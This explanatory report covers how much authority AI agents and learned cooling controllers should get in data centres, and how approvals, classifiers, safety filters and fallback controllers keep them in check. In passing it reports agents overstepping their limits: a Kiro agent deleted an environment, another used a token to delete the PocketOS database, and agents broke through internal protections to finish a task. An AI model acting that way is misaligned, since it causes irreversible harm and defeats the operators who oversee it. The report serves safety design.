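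Learned models fit this scheme poorly. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from records of similar parts. They control systematic failures with a disciplined process, tracing each requirement through the design and code to a test. A learned model's errors are systematic, but engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "open the valve at 27°C" through the code because no line corresponds to it. Testing every line of code also reveals little, because a typical neural network performs much the same arithmetic whatever the input. The model's error rate also depends on how often unfamiliar conditions arise, so it can change over time.

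CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same alarm could produce different responses on different days. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a way to decide where AI might be acceptable, based on how close the AI is to the safety function. At one extreme the AI makes the safety decision, and at the other it is so well separated that it can't affect the function. A middle category covers AI that has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing it to operate more often. The cooling optimiser falls into this middle category because warmer water leaves the takeover less time to work.

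The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. They can't fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and suitable ways to demonstrate them. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, while a language model in charge of a safety function would very likely be Class III. One remedy in the report is to have a conventional system supervise the AI and restrict its output, as the local controller and the setpoint cap do in the example.

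TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a supplier can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. The draft TS 22440 should change that, with one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for worked examples. Until it is final, a buyer who wants a SIL rating should ask for it on the conventional protection and require that this protection keeps working whatever the AI does.

No comparable target exists for an agent that changes software. IEC 61508 covers harm from equipment, and CISA notes that safety certification and AI standards are not yet aligned in operational technology. An operator who wants to limit how often an agent may delete live data will have to write that limit into the contract.

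## Dividing decisions between the system and people

Neither the law nor the standards specify which actions an AI may take without asking. The answer depends on the action, since a system that can safely restart a program may be bad at choosing which database to delete. Zhao and colleagues pair each level of authority with minimum safeguards. The table merges their two lowest levels, because a person chooses the evidence and acts on it in both.

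| Authority | What the system may do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Rank, summarise or recommend | Sources and uncertainty shown with each answer |
| Investigate | Choose its own queries but change nothing | Read-only tools, a query budget, a log and a rule for when to stop |
| Act after approval | Carry out an action that a person has approved | A check of conditions beforehand, a preview and a rollback |
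| Act alone | Carry out reversible actions of a kind approved in advance | Limits on each action, a trial on a small part first, a check of the result and an off switch |

None of the audited language-model systems worked at the approval level, so evidence about approval comes mainly from programmers who use coding agents.

### Four tests for each action

**Can people undo the action?** An action is reversible only if someone has tested the rollback and it would finish before serious harm occurs. Deleting a hospital's data, for example, isn't reversible if patients could be seriously harmed during the six hours it takes to restore the back-up.

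**How far does its effect reach?** The operator should count everything that depends on the thing being changed. If nobody knows what depends on it, as with email and the hotel chlorine alarm that relied on it, it is safer to assume a wide reach.

Whether a person or the system should respond to a failure depends partly on how fast the response must be. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argues that people can shut down a process by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is wrong. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

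Whether a decision should go to the system or to people depends partly on how well people can check the result. Operators can tell from the room temperature within minutes whether a new setpoint works, but a mistaken deletion can look like a success until somebody needs the data.

Applied to some typical actions, the tests might give these answers:

| Action | Undo | Reach | Time available | Check | Authority |
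|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of a program | Yes | One program | Seconds to minutes | Easy | Act alone |
| Move a setpoint within a tested range | Yes | One room | Minutes | Easy | Act alone |
| Roll back a release in every region | Usually | All customers | Minutes | Fairly easy | Act after approval |
| Delete a data store | No | Every service that uses it | Days | Hard | Act after approval |
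| Change fire-suppression settings | Not after a fire | People in the building | Days | Hard | Advise only |

Some actions, such as cutting the power to an overheating row of servers, are both urgent and irreversible. A person is too slow to make these decisions, and an AI's mistake would be permanent. They should instead follow a fixed rule that engineers have tested in advance, as in the example room, where a local controller had one minute to take over.

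Whether the system should act alone can depend on the state of the plant, so its permission to do so should lapse when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, for example when the standby chiller is out for repair.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks each proposed action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of safe ones, and sends any action on neither list to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too broad, the gate blocks safe actions, but overly fine categories take a lot of work to keep up to date.

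Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and only the file's history reveals the problem. The tests should therefore cover the combined result of a sequence of steps as well as each step.

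### When approval is worth the delay

Approval costs time, so it should prevent more loss than the delay causes. It pays when

c × e × L > D

where c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, e is the system's error rate, L is the loss from an error and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose that waiting five minutes for a reviewer costs $3,000 in lost business. The figures for two actions, which are illustrative, give opposite answers:

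- Restarting a program goes wrong 2% of the time and then costs $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, so even a perfect reviewer would save only $100 for a $3,000 delay. The restart should be automatic.
- Deleting a data store goes wrong 0.1% of the time and then costs $20 million. The expected loss is 0.001 × $20,000,000 = $20,000. Approval pays if reviewers catch more than 3,000 / 20,000 = 15% of errors.

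Reviewers may fall short of the 15% threshold, even though it looks easy to pass. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the AI company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. At that rate, reviewing a deletion would save 0.136 × $20,000 = $2,720, slightly less than the delay costs.

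That result doesn't mean the agent should delete data stores by itself, because an expected loss of $20,000 would outweigh the benefit of most deletions. It is better to reduce D or L. Deletions are rarely urgent, so the reviewer can usually take until the next day, which brings D close to zero. The operator can reduce L by keeping deleted data recoverable. If the data can be restored for 48 hours and staff notice 99 out of 100 mistakes in that time, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $200. The deletion is then more like a restart, and approval costs more than it saves when a delay is expensive.

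The formula omits the cost of rejecting legitimate requests. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best of four approval screens rejected 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrongful rejection causes another delay costing $3,000, the threshold for the deletion rises from 15% to about 17%.

A formula based on expected loss treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $20,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss should require human approval whatever the formula's result. An operator also cannot sensibly put a price on every harm to a patient, so some actions should need approval regardless of what the delay costs the business.

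### An AWS agent that investigates alarms

Most of the work in an incident is finding out what happened, and an agent can do that without permission to change anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an AWS team that uses an agent for triage, the early work of deciding whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. The agent runs on Kiro, the tool that deleted the Cost Explorer environment in December 2025, but here it has read-only access to AWS accounts.

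At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday in 2026, an alarm went off because an AI model's responses were stalling. A dispatcher program started an agent session for the new ticket. The agent has an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches the alarm. It measured the problem, ruled out competing explanations and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, linking each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided whether to escalate the problem or fix a bug.

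According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads. This measures the agent's workload better than its risk, since one bad write can do more damage than a thousand reads. Reads can also be dangerous, as when the agent that deleted the PocketOS database first read a token that allowed it to do so. Read-only access should therefore exclude passwords and tokens.

The agent also drafts new playbooks after unfamiliar incidents, and engineers review them. This review matters because a wrong instruction could mislead every later investigation. The team admits that its system for storing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

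This account comes from the developer, which sells the product, and the investigations described may be among the agent's best. The account is good evidence that the arrangement is workable, but weak evidence of how often the diagnoses are right. An engineer who receives a finished diagnosis at 2:46 a.m. may also be inclined to accept it.

### Why supervision gets worse with time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement should be most useful. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did no better than people without help and adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

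Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they approve them by reflex. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, but most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. The experiment with planted commands provides better evidence, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the deletion example, requiring approval would be worthwhile with a fresh reviewer but not with a tired one. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

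Many people switch off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and computer files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

Reviewers' scrutiny can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

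A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is ready for more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who has spent months only watching may overcorrect, make the process swing, and then struggle to tell whether the plant or their own control is at fault. Since people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than normal despite being out of practice.

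Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. When they controlled plants by hand, they used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on little information.

People can't make up for this by watching more closely, either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of noticing when the alarms fail. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the staff are poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

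A good controller can hide a developing fault. If an air filter in a server room slowly clogs, the controller speeds up the fans to compensate, so the temperature stays normal until the fans can go no faster. An alarm on unusual fan speed would reveal the fault earlier than a temperature alarm.

Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls skill decay "an often-overlooked operational risk" for data centres. Field evidence is scarce in any industry. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested directly whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. The study followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced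 it and 22.4% in the three months after.

The fall may have other causes. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics noted that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. The mechanism Bainbridge described is plausible, but nobody yet knows how much skill data centre staff would lose, or how quickly.

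### What helps reviewers catch errors

Better information on the approval screen makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
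| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Rearranging made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens.

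People took 17 seconds longer with the best screen than with the simplest. In the deletion example, where five minutes cost $3,000, the extra time would cost about $170, and catching 76% of errors instead of 45% would save about another $6,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people stay alert when half the requests they see are unsafe, whereas a reviewer of deletions with a 0.1% error rate would see 999 good requests for each bad one. The rarity of bad requests may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who each saw one planted command, did so much worse.

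Asking for approval less often should also help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. People may disagree with plans more, but plans are also more worth reading. An operator could ask an engineer to approve a repair plan once, then let the agent carry out the reversible steps without further requests.

An automatic check can take over much of the routine reviewing. In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier, a model that screens each command, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. A person who reviews only what has passed a good automatic check may add little, so an operator who uses both should put the lower rate of 5% into the formula. Anthropic sells the product but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

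Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals. Both measures are inexpensive, but their study tested neither. An operator can check whether they work by planting a few harmless test requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which also gives the value of c. The tests should replace only the text of a request, so that approving it has no effect, and staff should know that such tests happen. Bainbridge warns that staging extra failures to keep people alert would make them distrust the automation.

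### Whether explanations help

Explanations can help a reviewer find an AI's mistakes, but they can also make those mistakes more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites an argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer.

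Explanations helped in one experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer avoided its mistakes 27.5% of the time and agreed with its correct answers 62.5% of the time. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 47.5% and 89.2%, and people's overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

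Even so, people who were given explanations still accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers. LSAT questions are also unusually suited to explanation, because everything needed to check the reasoning is on the page. An engineer who reads "the payment program is running out of memory" can't check it without the memory readings. Explanations for operators should therefore link each claim to its evidence, as the AWS agent's do. They should also identify the evidence that would prove the diagnosis wrong, so the engineer knows where to look first.

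Another option is to split a decision into smaller questions that people answer without seeing the system's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who worked this way did not show the same pattern of overreliance. For example, a reviewer could confirm which database is live, and when its last back-up ran, before seeing which one the agent proposes to delete.

### Keeping staff in practice

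Bainbridge recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of investigating as well as set responses. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so staff trained only to follow them will be poorly prepared for the rest.

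Data centre engineers could stay in practice by running the cooling without the AI for an hour on a mild day, or by diagnosing every tenth minor alarm themselves before they see the agent's answer. This practice takes up some of the time that automation saves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

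An agent could also give hints rather than answers when an incident isn't urgent. The best evidence for this comes from schoolwork. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 scored 17% lower in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss.

### Agents as first responders

The practical dispute is over whether an agent should respond first to a failure, with people joining only if it gets stuck. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Boris Tane, 2026) argues that it should. Companies set their alarms to ignore small problems to avoid waking engineers. An agent can examine thousands of weak signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual, and find faults before customers notice. Tane wants agents to dismiss false alarms, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, with the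 evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product for this purpose.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but warns about those an agent can't handle and tries to fix anyway. People then arrive late to a problem that was already too hard for the agent and that its attempts have made worse. They may have to work against the agent as it keeps making changes. Hochstein expects such incidents to be strange as well as severe, because agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague would not. Hochstein's example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents broke through internal protections to complete their task.

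Neither offers data on outcomes. The AWS outage of October 2025 supports Hochstein's concern, since engineers had to switch off conventional automation that was removing healthy equipment. Bainbridge's point that people need time to understand a plant suggests that calling them last would make a hard incident more difficult to handle. But many alarms turn out to be nothing, and for those Tane is probably right that a quick look at a graph is not worth waking an engineer.

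The main question is whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. Tane proposes a trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alarm for two weeks, while engineers count how often they reach a conclusion it missed. This is an easy way to begin, but it can't settle the question, because if the alarm is nearly always false, an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would score well.

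The two positions differ less on investigation than on repair. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent with permission to make changes, so an agent that responds first with read-only access avoids most of it. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, another developer's account of its own product, describes a compromise for failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. An agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and most fixes go to an engineer for review. A separate agent may raise or lower the share of traffic that uses a new feature, a change that is easy to reverse.

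An operator who wants an agent to make repairs can limit the damage a bad incident could do. After one failed repair, the agent should lose its permission to make changes and call an engineer. For a serious alarm, the system should call the engineer when the agent starts work, so that they have time to understand the situation before they are needed. The engineer should also have a single switch that stops every agent at once and a chronological list of the agents' changes.

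## Keeping a learned cooling controller within safe limits

A learned controller that adjusts cooling every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Nobody could review them all properly, so engineers have to build the limits into the software and equipment around the controller. The best-known example of this is the system Google announced in 2018.

### From advice to direct control at Google

Google (2016) reported that machine learning from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had cut the energy its data centres used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage the system only made recommendations. It used some models to search for efficient settings and others to predict temperatures and pressures an hour ahead, so that the recommendations would stay within the plant's limits.

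The operators learned from the advice that, for example, spreading the cooling load over more equipment could save energy. But following it took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that resulted. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted energy use and temperature under different combinations of settings. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety limits. The data centre's local control system checked the settings before applying them.

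Google used eight safety mechanisms. Gamble and Gao explain some of them only briefly, so the right-hand column lists the failure each would most plausibly prevent.

| Mechanism | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which rule out actions with low confidence | The AI acts on a poor prediction in unfamiliar conditions |
| Two checks on each action, one in the cloud and one on site | A software fault or corrupted command gets past a single check |
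| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | The connection drops and the plant keeps following an old command |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | An action that looked safe turns out badly and nobody notices |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | The AI stays in charge after going wrong |
| Smooth transfer during that switch | A sudden change of settings upsets the plant |
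| Conventional rules as a back-up | The AI is off and nothing else can run the cooling |
| Human override at any time | People see a danger that the software can't detect |

Several of the eight barriers rely on the same sensors, so they can fail together. If a temperature sensor reads 3°C too low, the prediction, both checks and the monitoring could all fail to show that a room is too warm. An operator copying this design should give the protective equipment its own sensors.

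Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, which Gamble and Gao attribute to the increase in training data. They measured the improvement against the plants' past performance, so other changes to the plants may have contributed.

Google limited the system's operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao don't give a figure for the savings lost. The gap between 40% and 30% is a poor estimate of that loss, because 40% is the maximum saving in cooling energy and 30% is the average saving in energy per unit of cooling.

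The percentage saving across a whole data centre is smaller. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) cites energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's estimate that cooling uses about 10% of a data centre's energy. At that share, a 30% cut in cooling energy would save about 3% of the total, though less efficient sites could save more.

Critics have pointed out that the 40% figure was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The figure remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

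*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller technical account. It describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Neither site was a data centre, but the core algorithm was similar to the one Google used in its data centres.

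### The objective and the constraints

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the safety limits separate from the reward. Luo and colleagues write the problem roughly as

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to x ≤ a ≤ y and c(s) ≤ u

The reward r is minus the energy used in each five-minute step, E is the average over chance events such as changes in the weather, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The first constraint keeps the settings, a, between x and y. The second applies to the sensor readings, s, over the next few minutes. For example, c(s) might be the highest water temperature in that time and u its upper limit.

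Software can guarantee the first constraint by refusing any setting outside the range, but it can't guarantee the second, because the water temperature also depends on the weather, the load and the equipment. The trials had 59 constraints on settings and 24 on readings.

These constraints were hard to write because building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the rules barred the AI from sensible actions that the conventional controller took, so the engineers relaxed those rules.

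### Why a penalty is not a limit

The simple cooling reward described earlier instead subtracts a penalty of λ for each degree over the limit, which discourages overheating but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a warmer setting saves seven units of energy at every step but takes the room 1°C over the limit on one step in 100. The penalty averages λ/100 per step, so the controller will choose the warmer setting whenever λ is below 700.

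A penalty of 1,000 would make the cooler setting more attractive, but only after the controller had learned from violations how often the warmer setting causes overheating.

A common method in constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Here C is the amount of violation in recent training, d is the amount the designer allows, and η (eta) sets the speed of adjustment. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but the method still learns from violations. It also controls their average, so many safe hours can offset a few severe violations.

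Penalties can also start before the limit. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used

penalty = ln(1 + e^(T − L))

where T is the air temperature and L is the limit. The penalty is 0.05 when the air is 3°C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 when it is 3°C above. A controller can therefore learn some caution from records of a room that never overheated, although those records can't show how the room behaves once it does.

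In a simulator, a controller can exceed safe limits without damaging anything. Meta trained its controller in one because learning on live equipment could break service requirements or overheat the servers (*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). However, a controller can learn to exploit errors in how the simulator models the real room.

### Learning from past records

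Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on records of how the plant has run, so the controller doesn't have to experiment on live equipment. But the records usually come from fixed rules that produce the same settings repeatedly. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on such records often made its predictions from the other readings, without using the settings. It scored well on ordinary accuracy tests but was useless for choosing settings.

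The engineers caught this with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, one chiller uses less power than two at a low cooling load, but more at a high load. The engineers took a recorded moment, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the model's prediction moved the right way. The average result of many such tests became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model.

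Even then, the model didn't learn the effect of some pumps that used a lot of power. The researchers eventually trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from periods when the conventional rules were. The AI's data were more varied because it tried a promising but uncertain setting in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. These experiments had to pass the same safety checks as its other decisions.

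Another danger is that a model may wrongly predict excellent results for settings that never appear in the records, and a controller searching for the best predicted result will tend to pick those settings. Zhan and colleagues countered this by rewarding their controller for staying close to recorded actions. They also built in knowledge of which sensors each cooling unit affects, which helped the model predict more accurately from limited data.

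### Estimating uncertainty

Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting values and with the data in a different order. Where the networks disagree, their predictions are probably less reliable. The controller accepted an action only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the ten predictions and α sets the degree of caution. With α = 1 and a limit of 27°C, an average prediction of 26.2°C passes if the spread is 0.5°C, because the total is 26.7°C. It fails if the spread is 1°C.

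The trials used α = 1. If the spread matched the true uncertainty and errors followed a bell curve, an action that only just passed would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit, compared with about 0.14% at α = 3. The building managers could tolerate small violations, but a server room may need the stricter setting.

The networks can also all make the same error. If a sensor has been reading 2°C too low for months, all ten will have trained on the same bad data, and the spread in their predictions will not reveal it.

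### Safety filters

A safety filter is a component that changes or blocks a learned controller's action if it would break a limit. One type replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which mathematicians call projecting it onto the safe set:

minimise (a − p)², with a in the safe set

where p is the setting the AI proposes and a is the one the plant receives.

Take a room where the air entering the servers is 5°C warmer than the chilled-water setpoint, give or take a model error of up to 1.5°C. If the air must not exceed 27°C, the highest safe setpoint is

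27 − 5 − 1.5 = 20.5°C

If the AI proposes 24°C, the filter cuts it to 20.5°C, but a proposal of 19°C passes unchanged. The filter doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal, so engineers can test the filter separately and keep it when they replace the AI. However, it covers only normal operation. A room may need a lower cap, such as the 20°C in the earlier example, to allow time for a takeover if cooling stops.

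The guarantee depends on the error estimate. If staff install denser racks and the error grows to 3°C, the filter will still allow a setpoint of 20.5°C, and the air could reach 28.5°C. The filter's log would show nothing wrong. With the correct estimate, the filter would have lowered the setpoint to 19°C, which would have used about 5% more chiller power.

A margin of 1.5°C may be too small for some models. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) tested two models on predictions such as the temperature of the air returning from the servers. The average error was within 5% for the model with built-in physics and 7% to 9% for the one without. On a prediction of 25.5°C, 5% is 1.3°C and 9% is 2.3°C. A filter has to allow for the largest error, which will exceed the average, and the test lasted only two days.

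If the controller makes one decision every five minutes, a margin wide enough for 99.9% of decisions would still be too narrow about 105 times a year, and many of those times could fall in the same heatwave. The operator should keep comparing predicted with measured temperatures, and widen the margin or switch the AI off when the difference approaches the assumed maximum.

Routine maintenance can also make the estimate wrong. In Luo and colleagues' trials, a chiller's own sensor sometimes read 1.1°C higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit applied. The AI learned to set that chiller 1.1°C above the limit, which brought the water in the main pipe exactly to the limit. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have made the water 1.1°C too warm until the AI adapted.

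Luo and colleagues used a different kind of filter. Their system generated about 100,000 possible actions, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and usually chose the remaining action with the best energy score. This can save more energy than taking the nearest safe action, but it takes more computing. Either kind of filter needs a fallback for when no safe action exists. In the trials, the fallback was to return control to the conventional rules.

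### Control barrier functions

The simple filter ignores the time a room takes to warm up or cool down. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how quickly the plant may approach a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the plant is safe, such as h = 27 − T for a room with a 27°C limit. At each step, the filter allows only actions for which

next h ≥ (1 − k) × current h

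where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.2, a room at 22°C has a margin of 5°C and must keep at least 4°C of it, so it may warm to 23°C by the next step. At 26°C, it may warm only to 26.2°C. As long as every step meets the condition, the room never passes 27°C.

The condition is only as reliable as the prediction of the next temperature. The equipment must also be able to meet the condition. If every chiller is already at full power on a hot afternoon, there may be no action that keeps the room below 26.2°C. A better h would account for spare cooling capacity as well as temperature, so that the filter acts while the equipment can still meet the condition.

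*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites studies that applied two related methods to data centre cooling. Shielding corrects an action after the AI has chosen it. Lyapunov methods use a mathematical measure of how far a system is from a stable state.

### Simplex and the fallback controller

The Simplex design assumes that the learned controller will sometimes fail. It adds a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to understand fully, and a switch that decides which of the two is in charge. The switch must act while the fallback can still keep the plant safe. For a server room, the rule could be to switch when

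T + e + w × (t₁ + t₂) ≥ L

T is the measured temperature, e is the largest sensor error, w is the fastest rate at which the room could warm, t₁ is the time until the next check, and t₂ is the time the fallback needs to take effect. If the limit is 32°C, the sensor error is 0.5°C, the room warms by 1°C a minute, checks happen every minute and the fallback needs 1.5 minutes, control must switch to the fallback at 29°C. If the room can actually warm by 2°C a minute, the switch must happen at 26.5°C.

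The rule for returning control to the AI should be stricter than the rule for removing it, or control could keep switching between the two controllers. A sensible rule would require the room to be well below the switching temperature and an engineer to have found the cause of the switch.

Luo and colleagues' trials had a similar arrangement. Conventional rules ran the plant by default and took over again if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Trane's staff then had to turn the AI back on by hand. The main difference from Simplex is that this switch could act after a limit had been broken. That may be acceptable in an office that gets slightly warm, but it is riskier in a server room.

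The switch can also respond to unfamiliar conditions. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard under which designers should define the conditions a system is meant to handle, detect when it is outside them and fall back safely. A cooling AI could hand over control when the weather is hotter than any in its training data, before the room starts to warm. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), which describes recommendations for the Frontier supercomputer in the United States, includes a similar check against the training data and limits how quickly settings may change.

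The fallback must itself cope with those conditions, which the conventional protection at Guy's Hospital failed to do in 2022.

### Trials in working buildings

Luo and colleagues compared their AI with Trane's conventional controller by running the two on alternate days for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often as the conventional controller did. This is a stronger test than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran in the same season.

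The savings were smaller in hot weather with a heavy load, when the equipment was already near full capacity and the AI had fewer choices. Those are also the most dangerous conditions for a server room. An operator could probably use a proven conventional controller on the hottest days and still keep most of the savings.

Zhan and colleagues tested their controller in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that served a video-sharing website. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. The data centre's operator first let it control four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. The table shows these units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

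| Units under AI control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Four | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Six | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The main result, a saving of 14% to 21%, covers only the air units and not the chillers that supply their cold water. In Room A, the units' power fell from about 24 kilowatts to just under 20, while the servers used more than 550, so the saving was less than 1% of the servers' power. The AI also tended to open the water valves slightly further, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. The researchers found no noticeable change in the water temperature or the speed of the chilled-water pumps, but they didn't report the chillers' power.

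The largest savings were measured over one day in Room A and just over two days in Room B, both in autumn, whereas the baseline came from two days in May. Before-and-after tests in the autumn also showed a clear fall in the units' energy use, so the difference in season is unlikely to explain all of the savings.

Over more than 2,000 hours, the air in front of the servers never exceeded its 25°C limit. The controller acted cautiously mainly because its reward included penalties and it stayed close to recorded actions. Each command averaged the AI's latest choice and its previous four. This prevents abrupt changes, but a new choice takes 20 minutes to have its full effect, which is too slow to protect a room that has lost its cooling.

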